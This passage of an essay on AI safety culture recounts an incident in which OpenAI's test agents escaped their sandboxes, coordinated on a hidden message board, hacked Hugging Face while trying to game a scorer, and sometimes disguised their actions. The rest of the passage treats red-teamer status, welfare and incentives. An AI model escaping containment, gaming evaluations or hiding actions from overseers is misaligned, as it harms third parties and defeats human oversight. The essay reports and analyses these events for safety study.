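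Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, brought this debate to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation, because even a sound system can do harm if people use it carelessly, and that an organisation that can't meet this standard shouldn't deploy AI in such settings. He also wanted AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses, including signs of complacency in the human team. Dietterich was mainly concerned with organisations that use AI, such as police forces with face-recognition software. In July 2026 it became more pressing to ask whether the firms that build the most capable models need to meet the same standard during development.

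### When the test itself does the harm

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed. The models worked as agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards off to see their full abilities, and kept them in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. Without being told to, the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

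The worked example doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a test can't do harm, even if it fails to help. Here, a safety test exposed another company to an attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what staff knew beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using an internal software service to leave messages for one another. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The service failed on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took it offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

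The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board, although the 27 June responders had already identified one. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI linked its own agents to it.

Problems were detected at least twice before the attack, but the information either didn't reach the right people or didn't persuade them to stop. This fits the claim that it matters whether people report problems, believe the reports and act on them. It is much weaker evidence that deadlines, rank or rewards interfered, because OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave that advice. They may have been under pressure to keep the tests running, or they may have failed to recognise behaviour that nobody had seen before.

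Both sides of the older debate could also cite the incident. Perrow would probably have noted that the agents got out by exploiting a service that was there partly as a safeguard, to reduce their direct contact with the internet. A Berkeley researcher would more likely point to 27 June, when a small, puzzling failure should have worried people more than it did.

### Who blames what

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to several causes. One is misaligned behaviour, in which the models acted against their developers' intentions. They tried to cheat on the test, and they kept going when tasks looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Tasks from that unsolved group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. The agents also picked up goals from one another.

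The other causes were previously unknown flaws in the software, a failure to apply existing safeguards to internal tests, and weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. This is especially relevant here because where to use the software was an organisational decision. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate may be too favourable.

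OpenAI wrote in its summary that the early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The summary comes closer to admitting a fault. The company's remedies are also partly organisational, since they include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to agents that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to satisfy the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the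 scorer worked, although OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for answers.

METR's account contains little about management, but this doesn't show that management was sound. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the company's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text flags. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the kind of inquiry METR had generally wanted, which would examine how the conditions of training and deployment gave rise to an agent's misbehaviour. Such an inquiry would cover earlier causes, but it would still start from the model and might never examine the launch schedule.

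California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office also called the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Better monitoring or training might be enough if staff missed the signs, but if they understood them and carried on, the problem lies with whoever set their priorities.

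International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these claims, which remain unproven. It also explains that Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents counts cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks on other companies. The state is seeking a court order, penalties and any profits the court ties to unlawful conduct, so it has reason to describe the facts in the way that looks worst for OpenAI.

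OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply could help show that its culture was no worse than its competitors', but it doesn't explain why the staff who knew about the message board in June hadn't made sure the leaders knew by July.

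### Robinson's essay and the replies

David Robinson had made the argument about culture six weeks before California sued. He resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there, having overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, at about the time that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. He said in it that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

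Robinson wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and researchers to develop new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking. He wanted leading firms to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and time to plan, so that one human error can't lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes in the air or reactors from melting down. He attributed this to the temperament of successful people in the industry. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that their approach starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

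OpenAI answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several personal replies in his newsletter, thezvi. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique substantial and correct, and said that practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thought firms should learn from real use, but said they had used the term to justify shipping products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" disagreed and called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

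Roon has a point, since commercial aviation also became safe partly through crash investigations. But Brundage's distinction seems central, because releasing a product with a known flaw teaches a firm little and still puts its users at risk. Learning from accidents also becomes harder to defend as the accidents get worse.

Robinson knew the company well and, according to Achiam, didn't arrive with fixed opinions about AI wiping out humanity. But he wrote safety reports and may not have seen how engineers made every decision. His essay also doesn't show that hiring people from aviation would have prevented the July attack. He uses nuclear plants as a model, though they were Perrow's leading example of systems that will have accidents however well people run them. Robinson could reply that Perrow was describing the limits of precautions that most AI firms don't yet take.

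### If alignment is an unsolved scientific problem

Alignment means getting AI systems to act according to human goals and values. Robinson himself said on a New York Times podcast that he considers it a science problem, because researchers have the resources and are putting in the effort but don't know how to do it. If so, even the best-run firm could have a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the essay. He agrees that OpenAI's culture is broken, but thinks the kind of safety practised in airports won't be enough for systems far more intelligent than people.

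In the worked example, this means the chance of detection may be closer to 0.1 than to 0.8, at least for the most serious faults. There are some signs of this. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although on a small scale. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that trend continues, organisational reform will achieve less and less without scientific progress.

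The chance of a fix may also be low if nobody knows how to train the fault out. But a firm can also act on a finding by restricting the model, keeping it off the internet, or not running it at all, and these options are more valuable when the firm doesn't understand the model. They require people who will admit that they don't understand what they have built, and managers who will accept the delay. The objection therefore refutes the idea, which some enthusiasts for safety culture come close to suggesting, that good organisation is sufficient. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that good organisation is necessary.

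### If "culture" is only a label

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the literature on safety culture in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She found that writers often treat it as a set of attitudes that managers can install, and neglect power and conflicts of interest within the organisation. People also tend to use the phrase after a disaster, to explain what happened. An investigator who knows that a plant exploded will easily find signs of carelessness, but plants that never explode may show the same signs.

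Some of the criticism of OpenAI came before the attack. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Jan Leike, who had led work on alignment there, had resigned and complained about the company's safety culture. This was more than two years before the incident, so his complaint was not made in hindsight. However, it was so general that it would have seemed to fit almost any later accident, and it therefore doesn't show that he had identified the cause of this one.

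Silbey's criticism applies strongly to Bonta's phrase about an internal culture, but much less to the record of 27 June. An investigator can ask who saw the alert, what they knew, whom they told and who could have stopped the run. These questions have definite answers and don't require the word "culture". Hindsight could still distort the investigator's judgment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many odd alerts its on-call staff had looked into and rightly left alone. The advice of 27 June might have been reasonable at the time if there were hundreds, but it looks worse if there were only a few. A firm could avoid much of this problem by recording every alert and every decision before anyone knows the outcome.

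Silbey's point about power also supports part of the argument. Describing a firm's deadlines, rank and rewards shows more about who gets their way than describing attitudes does, and it suggests more specific changes than telling everyone to care.

### If competition leaves firms little choice

One objection to this argument is that managers' habits matter little because the market would punish better ones. A firm that delays a model for safety may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. Similar incidents at several firms give this objection some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real-world systems during testing before release. When several competitors have the same kind of failure, a shared cause, such as competition or the technology itself, becomes more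 plausible than one firm's bad habits. However, companies that recruit from the same small pool of people may also share those habits.

Competition can't explain everything that went wrong, because some precautions would have taken few resources. Telling the leaders of the July response what the June responders had learned wouldn't have let a competitor take over the market. Running existing monitoring software on internal tests would have required computing power, but OpenAI found that power after the attack. It also paused some training and accepted what it calls significant cost and delays to its research, so it evidently had more room for caution than its earlier practice suggested. But a frightening incident may have created that room by making customers and governments more tolerant of delay, and it could shrink as memories fade.

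Safety culture also seems to differ among firms under similar pressure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff, though he finds its grasp of the problems woefully insufficient too. This is one observer's impression, and Anthropic's own incidents suggest that more conscientious staff may not be enough to prevent such failures.

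The objection is more convincing for expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model for six months while a competitor releases its own. A firm could reward its testers generously, listen to every finding and still decide that it would lose too much by waiting. For such decisions, changes inside one company probably need support from rules that also bind its competitors.

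## The status and working conditions of testers

Raising the status of testers costs a firm far less than holding back a finished model, and the firm can do it whatever its competitors do. Status is the esteem, rank and career prospects that a job carries. A tester has high status when engineers ask for her opinion, when her grade matches that of the people whose work she tests, and when ambitious colleagues want to join her team.

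A tester's status probably matters most when a manager decides whether to believe a report. Most managers cannot check a finding themselves days before a launch, so they judge it partly by who reported it. Over several years, status also affects how many faults a firm finds, because skilled people avoid or leave a job that their colleagues look down on.

### Status without money, numbers or power

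Status often goes together with pay, headcount and formal power, but not always. A contract tester may earn a high daily rate and never meet the people who design the product. By contrast, Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies may reward some outside experts with prestige, free use of a model or the hope of a job instead of money.

Testers' status does not depend on how many of them a firm employs, since a firm may have a single specialist whom every engineer consults before starting work. Status also differs from formal power. A junior compliance officer may have to sign off every release, though everyone treats her signature as a formality and nobody wants her job. A celebrated safety researcher may draw large audiences within the company and still have no say over launch dates. Higher pay or a real veto would probably raise a tester's standing somewhat, but a firm that only hires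 more testers may still ignore them.

### Why engineers avoid testing careers

Companies have employed people to look for bugs in ordinary software for decades, which makes software testing the best long-run comparison. Luiz Fernando Capretz, an engineer at Western University in Canada, has spent years asking students and professionals what they think of the job. de Souza Santos, Capretz and colleagues (2023), in *Myths and Facts about a Career in Software Testing*, bring together earlier surveys of 648 students in seven countries. The students said whether they would take up a testing career:

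| Country | Students | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 92 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Canada | 85 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| China | 99 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| India | 70 | 7% | 47% | 45% |
| Malaysia | 82 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Pakistan | 88 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| United Arab Emirates | 132 | 23% | 53% | 24% |

Overall, roughly one student in five said they would choose testing. De Souza Santos and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that students with no interest always far outnumber those who would choose it. The two groups are about equal in Brazil and the Emirates, and in Malaysia five times as many students would choose testing as have no interest. The Indian figures match those in *Why a Testing Career Is Not the First Choice of Engineers* (2016), where five of 70 computer-engineering students answered "yes" and none "certainly yes".

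Low status is only one of students' objections to testing jobs. In *What Pakistani Computer Science and Software Engineering Students Think about Software Testing?* (2023), 60% of the 88 respondents thought the job difficult or complex and 41% thought it tedious. Thirty per cent mentioned poor career progression, 25% said that projects treat testers as second-class citizens, and 20% mentioned lower pay. But most students have never worked as testers, so these answers are mainly evidence of the job's reputation.

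Waychal, Capretz and colleagues asked 220 software professionals in four countries to list the advantages and drawbacks of a testing career (*Practitioners' Testimonials about Software Testing*, 2021). The researchers labelled one group of complaints "second-class citizen". These complaints were that testers had no say in the design, joined projects late, and took the blame for poor quality while developers got the credit for good quality. One respondent mentioned a joke that monkeys could do testing.

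These complaints made up 46% of the drawbacks that the Indians listed, compared with 24% in Canada, 15% in Cuba and 7% in China. The difference may have little to do with nationality. The 22 Indians were all working testers, whom the researchers met at a testing conference. The 20 Canadians were graduates of a software engineering programme, and the 34 Chinese were taking part-time university courses. *Studies on the Software Testing Profession* (Capretz, Waychal and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same 220 people, describes the 144 Cubans as software developers. People who test software every day may be more aware of how others treat testers.

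De Souza Santos and colleagues also put the questions to 63 people in the industry, who averaged nearly nine years' experience. Among the testers, 93% intended to stay in testing. They liked the challenge, the supply of jobs and the chance to learn. Their most common complaints were lack of recognition (21%), uncompetitive pay (19%) and low visibility (16%). The researchers found respondents through their own contacts, and people who hated testing had presumably left, so 93% is probably too high. The complaints are still informative because they come from people who enjoy the work. The main problem seems to be how firms treat testers, which a firm can change more easily than the nature of the job.

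AI red teaming starts out more glamorous than ordinary testing. Gillespie and colleagues report that Google's short film about its leading red-teamers has had over a million views. But a well-known team's fame does little for testers like the part-time interns who made up one team in the Chinese interview study.

### Microsoft gets rid of the job

In *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, Gergely describes a job that Microsoft created, probably in the 1990s, for engineers who wrote code to test other people's code. These testers had their own career ladder, with test architect and test manager near the top. Microsoft commonly employed one tester for every two developers, and Gergely's team at Skype had six testers and twelve developers. Even so, some of the developers looked down on the testers, who knew they would have better prospects as developers.

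In July 2014 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's new chief executive, said that it often made sense for developers to test their own code instead of leaving it to a separate team. HeraldNet's *CEO outlines new vision for Microsoft* reports that he was also raising designers and data scientists to the same level as engineers. So Microsoft was willing to change which jobs carried status, but it promoted other specialists and abolished the separate testing role.

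Microsoft announced that month that it would cut 18,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, over the next year (Kell, 2014, *Microsoft to slash 18,000 jobs over the next year*). Most of these jobs were in the Nokia phone business, but Gergely says the company also cut many testing jobs, though Microsoft didn't say how many. The Seattle Times reported that testers in the operating-systems group had suffered especially badly, but its source was the comments on an anonymous blog. The testers who stayed became software engineers.

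Gergely thinks the change went fine. His next team had already merged the two jobs unofficially, and people stopped arguing about whether to fix the bugs testers reported. Brian Harry, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote in 2017 that separate testers had left developers with too little responsibility for quality, and that quality had been improving since the merger. In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, a former tester calls life without the title "awesome". Petri's *Microsoft’s Modernized Development Workflow Begins To Show Cracks* is less favourable. None of these accounts compares similar products made with and without dedicated testers, so they can't show whether the merger helped.

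Merging the jobs of tester and developer closes the gap in status, and it suits a website whose engineers can fix a bug the same afternoon. It is riskier for the counselling chatbot, because the developers would probably test only for harms they had already thought of. Gergely himself found that the former testers were very good at noticing unusual cases he had missed. A firm that stops training or hiring people for this skill may gradually lose it.

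### How security researchers became respectable

People who looked for security flaws in other companies' software without being asked initially had lower standing than software testers, but eventually gained higher standing. In 2005, the network company Cisco sued Michael Lynn after he described a flaw in its routers at a security conference. In 2008, Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from giving a talk on weaknesses in its fare cards.

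Researchers and companies gradually settled on a practice called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many firms' products, helped make 90 days a common limit. The deadline gave outsiders influence over repairs even though they had no formal power inside the company.

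Recognition grew alongside this practice. Companies began thanking researchers by name in their security notices. A public catalogue of known flaws, started in 1999, gave each flaw a number that its finder could cite in job applications. Consultancies and company security teams hired people with good records, and bug bounties paid others for individual reports.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make computers of that kind safer. It doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Many researchers already had credit and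 paid work by then, so their standing can't have depended mainly on this policy, though it removed a legal threat they had faced.

Public credit is probably the easiest of these steps to extend to AI testers. A company can credit the people who found a problem by name in the safety report it publishes with a model. Paid work can also be extended to testers, provided firms pay outside experts in money.

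Disclosure deadlines are harder to apply to AI models. Cisco could issue a patch for its router, but nobody may know how to train a fault out of a model within 90 days, and the same attack may work on other companies' models. Publishing the attack could then help attackers more than users. A tester could instead describe the type of failure and the company's response, leaving out the exact wording of the attack.

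The Justice Department's policy would help AI testers least. An employee already has permission to attack her firm's model. An outsider may worry more that the company will close her account, which the policy doesn't address. A chatbot's dangerous diet advice also may not count as a security flaw. In 2024 a group led by researcher Shayne Longpre asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

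Unlike most employees, security researchers could also publish their findings, so their reputations depended on other experts instead of the company whose product they had shown to be flawed. A red-teamer who has signed a confidentiality agreement must usually rely on her own managers to recognise her work.

### Contract work and distressing material

How a firm treats a job shows other staff how much it values the people who do it. Gillespie and colleagues worry that AI companies are moving red teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, as social media companies did with content moderation. Workers at these vendors have less legal protection and few routes to a better job. Firms may not reward even permanent employees for knowledge of languages, history or ethics. Gillespie and colleagues draw on studies of related work and the history of social media, and don't measure how much testing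 has moved to vendors.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming differs from content moderation because the tester helps to create the material. She plays an abuser or extremist, coaxes the model into a harmful answer, documents it, and starts again. They compare this with evidence that taking part in harm can be worse for people than witnessing it. Several studies of US veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who had killed, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen.

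The comparison with killing a person is weak because typing to a chatbot is so different. A virtual reality experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated, and they still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, as in much red teaming. The experiment suggests that knowing the victim isn't real doesn't fully protect a tester from distress, but it doesn't show that the distress will last.

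Much of the direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22, all of whom moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems. One person had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language. A survey respondent described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money". The researchers found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. They call part of this distress moral injury, the harm of acting against one's own values.

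Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and most of them did other content work too. On average, survey respondents also reported milder effects than the people quoted. They rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Red-teamers handled such material for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the whole group did so for 30 to 40. Pendse and colleagues also mention an early study in which Anthropic's red-teamers felt positive about the task. The risk seems real for some testers, but nobody yet knows how many face it.

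### What might protect them

Pendse and colleagues suggest protections for red-teamers borrowed from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. They didn't test these protections on red-teamers, and the evidence for each differs.

Under rotation, managers would give each tester a mixture of assignments, so that nobody spends months on child abuse or suicide. The idea comes from research on social workers, which recommended that managers vary caseloads to prevent emotional exhaustion. The researchers didn't compare offices that rotated cases with offices that didn't. Rotation can also make testing less thorough, because a tester who has spent months learning how extremists write will notice more than a newcomer. And it has to include everyone. At P3's company in China, men left the work on pornography and women ended up doing all of it.

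The evidence for limiting testers' exposure to harmful material is somewhat better. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who handled such material for more hours a week slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was stronger for hours worked without a break (0.43). These moderate correlations don't prove that the material caused the poor sleep, since the people with the longest hours may also have had the worst jobs in other respects. Still, a firm could cheaply cap uninterrupted sessions while it waits for better studies.

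Moderators can also blur an image, slow a video or turn off the sound, but these tools don't make a written threat less disturbing. Some red-teamers instead used a prepared list of harmful prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have come up with them. A fixed list leaves less room for the imagination that makes red teaming useful, so it probably suits repeat tests better than the search for new faults.

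All 67 survey respondents had access to professional support, and 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Those who used it rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5 on average. One interviewee thought the counselling sessions were a waste because the rules didn't allow discussion of problems outside work. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which access to services was associated with lower distress, but using them was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails.

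Low use of counselling doesn't show that testers are well. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who judged a red-teaming event safe because no one had used the on-call therapists. Testers may worry that a counsellor will tell their employer what they say, or will be upset by the details. A service that is independent of the firm and explains what it keeps confidential would address the first worry, and counsellors with experience of this kind of work might address the second.

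Actors debrief after a performance by discussing the role with others, and they "de-role" by doing something to mark the return to their own identity. A red-teamer might use a separate username for attacks, log out of it at the end of a session, and then talk to colleagues about which tactics worked and how it felt to use them. In a study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed. This suggests debriefing could help, but friendlier teams may have both more conversation and less distress.

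A firm should probably keep debriefing voluntary. A 2002 Cochrane review of medical trials found that a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event didn't prevent post-traumatic stress, and one of the trials suggested that it could do harm. These sessions were for individual victims of accidents and other traumas, so the result may not apply to regular conversations among testers, but it is a reason not to assume that talking always helps.

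Pendse and colleagues also recommend telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. Moderators in an earlier study felt most motivated when they learned they had helped save someone. This would take almost no effort for a firm that acts on testers' findings, but it would be awkward for one that doesn't.

### Stress among people with plenty of prestige

None of this would do much about stress at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models. Several of its employees have gone on sick leave because of it, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which summarises a Financial Times report of September 2026. The Financial Times's sources blamed an intense testing schedule and fears about how quickly companies were introducing more capable models. A former employee said that believing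 you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

The report doesn't say what share of the institute's staff this affected, and people who have had a bad time are more likely to speak to a journalist. But it is still evidence that prestige doesn't guarantee good working conditions. The institute is one of the most respected testers of AI in the world, and its staff seem to have suffered partly because they thought their work was so important. Someone who feels responsible for preventing a catastrophe will find it hard to go home at six. More staff, longer testing periods and managers who send people home would probably help more than further praise.

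### Four ways to raise status

A senior career track lets a tester rise without becoming a manager or a developer. Capretz and colleagues cite research from 2000 that found the most skilled testers tended to leave for programming or design, a problem such a track would address. But Microsoft had a career track, and testers there still did better by switching out of testing. A firm can check whether its own track works by counting the people who move from development into testing and noting how senior they are.

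Equal pay grades would remove one reason for leaving. They would also make it harder for a product manager to dismiss a tester as junior, at least where colleagues know each other's grades. Of the four measures, this is probably the best one to start with because employees can check whether it has happened. But contractors and vendors' staff have no grade, so the measure would improve the status of few testers at a firm that leaves most of its testing to temporary workers.

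Crediting testers by name costs a firm little money and has precedent in security research. But it may encourage testers to look for spectacular attacks rather than dull faults that hurt more people. A firm could reduce this effect by crediting the engineer who repaired a fault alongside the tester who found it, and by basing rewards on the harm the fault could have caused. Credit should also be optional, because a tester who spends her days impersonating extremists may not want them to know her name.

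David Robinson's essay also suggests hiring people from aviation and nuclear power. They would bring habits that AI firms lack, such as stopping when a small event is unexplained. They might also have more authority than a young tester, because they can describe accidents they have seen. However, they trained on machines whose failures engineers understand much better than those of AI systems. If a firm gives one of them a mid-level post with no staff to supervise, the appointment will be good publicity but change little. No study has tested whether such hiring makes AI systems safer.

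### Would prestige make testers less useful?

Prestige could separate testers from the people who fix the problems they find. Gergely remembers an "us and them" feeling between developers and testers at Skype, and says that having dedicated testers tempted developers to leave even basic checks to them. An elite red team might make this division worse, and its members could lose interest in ordinary products.

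Rotating developers through the red team for a few months would help, since they would take what they learned back to their old teams. Some professionals surveyed by Waychal and colleagues thought that time in testing made developers care more about quality. Rotation would also show how much status testing has, because good developers will resist the posting if they think it will damage their careers.

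The other risk is that a senior tester has more to lose. A firm that has given her a high grade, shares and a place in executive meetings can take them away, and she may start to see a launch as the executives do. But low status doesn't make testers independent either. P8, the hired tester in the weather case, ended up wanting the other side to win. An intern who hopes for a permanent job has at least as much reason to keep quiet as a senior scientist, and fewer people will listen if she speaks.

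The effect of giving testers higher status depends largely on who confers it. If the head of a product decides whether a tester gets promoted, a higher rank gives that manager more to offer her for keeping quiet. Security researchers could risk annoying companies because their reputation came from outside those companies. A firm could give its testers some of the same independence by letting them publish suitable findings and by having senior testers from other parts of the company, or from outside it, judge their promotions. Pendse and colleagues propose a cross-company association, modelled on the American actors' union, to bargain over conditions and arrange health cover for contract workers. It could also give testers a professional reputation that survives a dispute with their employer.

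## What firms reward, fund and allow time for

Fair promotions can help a tester over several years, but her firm also decides every week how to reward her work and how much time and equipment to give her. Those decisions favour work whose results managers can see. The firm can count the people who use a voice feature that a developer adds to the counselling chatbot, but nobody can identify the people who avoided harm because the tester stopped the chatbot from praising users for skipping meals.

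Counting the tester's findings doesn't solve this, because a short list may reflect a safe product or a poor search. METR (2026) faced the same ambiguity when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR was partly reassured, because a company that notices and reports a model's open misbehaviour would probably also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

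People can dispute the value of even very large prevention efforts. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000. Little went wrong on the day, and people still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary.

### Firms that reward rescues

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) investigates why firms so often abandon improvements that work. Its title comes from a complaint that an engineer at a car company made to the two management researchers. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors.

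Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap". In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on the firm's capability, meaning how much good output each hour produces. Training, maintenance and tracing the causes of faults build capability, but with a delay of months, or of years in complex work such as product development. Without upkeep, capability slowly declines. A manager who is behind schedule can therefore cancel maintenance and get more output immediately, because capability won't fall until later. When it does, the team falls further behind, and she cancels more maintenance.

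Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much harder people work under pressure. Suppose a manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. Each worker finds two by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager can't see where the hours came from, so she credits all six to harder work, when only two were. When performance drops months later, she will probably blame the workers and press harder.

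The trap also affects who gets promoted. A firm with constant emergencies depends on and rewards people who rescue late projects. Once in charge, they tend to favour people like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that this was how he had reached his position. In every organisation studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

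At the chatbot company, the chief executive would probably thank an engineer who worked three nights to fix dangerous diet advice after a newspaper exposed it. The chief executive probably wouldn't thank a colleague who had prevented the problem by persuading the team at the design stage to keep the chatbot from discussing dieting.

Some firms have escaped the trap. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15% less of the time. It developed a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw what happened when they neglected planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. At a British Petroleum refinery in Ohio that used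 the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

The plants that joined may have had better managers to begin with, so the programme may not explain all of the improvement. The results also depended on pumps breaking often enough for prevention to show up in the totals, even though nobody can point to a particular breakdown that was prevented. AI testers often lack failures that frequent. A chatbot company could track common harms, such as bad diet advice, in the same way if it sampled conversations every month and published the rate internally. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe that might happen once in twenty years.

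### When one task is easier to measure than another

Paying people for results can backfire when a job has several parts, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

The same model can describe an employee who divides her effort between building features and testing. The firm can measure the features but not the testing, so it pays her a salary plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of feature work. Let B₁ be what one more hour on features is worth to the firm, and B₂ what one more hour of testing is worth. If features were her only task and the firm could measure them perfectly, the best bonus would be α = B₁, the full value of the hour. With two tasks it is

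α = B₁ − dB₂

where d is the number of testing hours that she gives up for each extra hour on features. Suppose a feature hour is worth 60 and a testing hour 100. If feature work displaces no testing, the best bonus is 60. If each feature hour displaces half an hour of testing, it falls to 10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −40, so the firm would do better to penalise feature work than to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also divides the result by a number greater than 1 when the measure is unreliable and the employee dislikes uncertain pay, which makes the best bonus smaller still.

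They also prove the stronger result that, if the work is worthless without its unmeasured part, a fixed salary beats any bonus tied to the measured part. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. This seems plausible for many testers, since the software testers surveyed mostly liked their work. It is less plausible where the salary is fixed but managers judge people for promotion by the features they ship.

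### Six for a feature, one for a test

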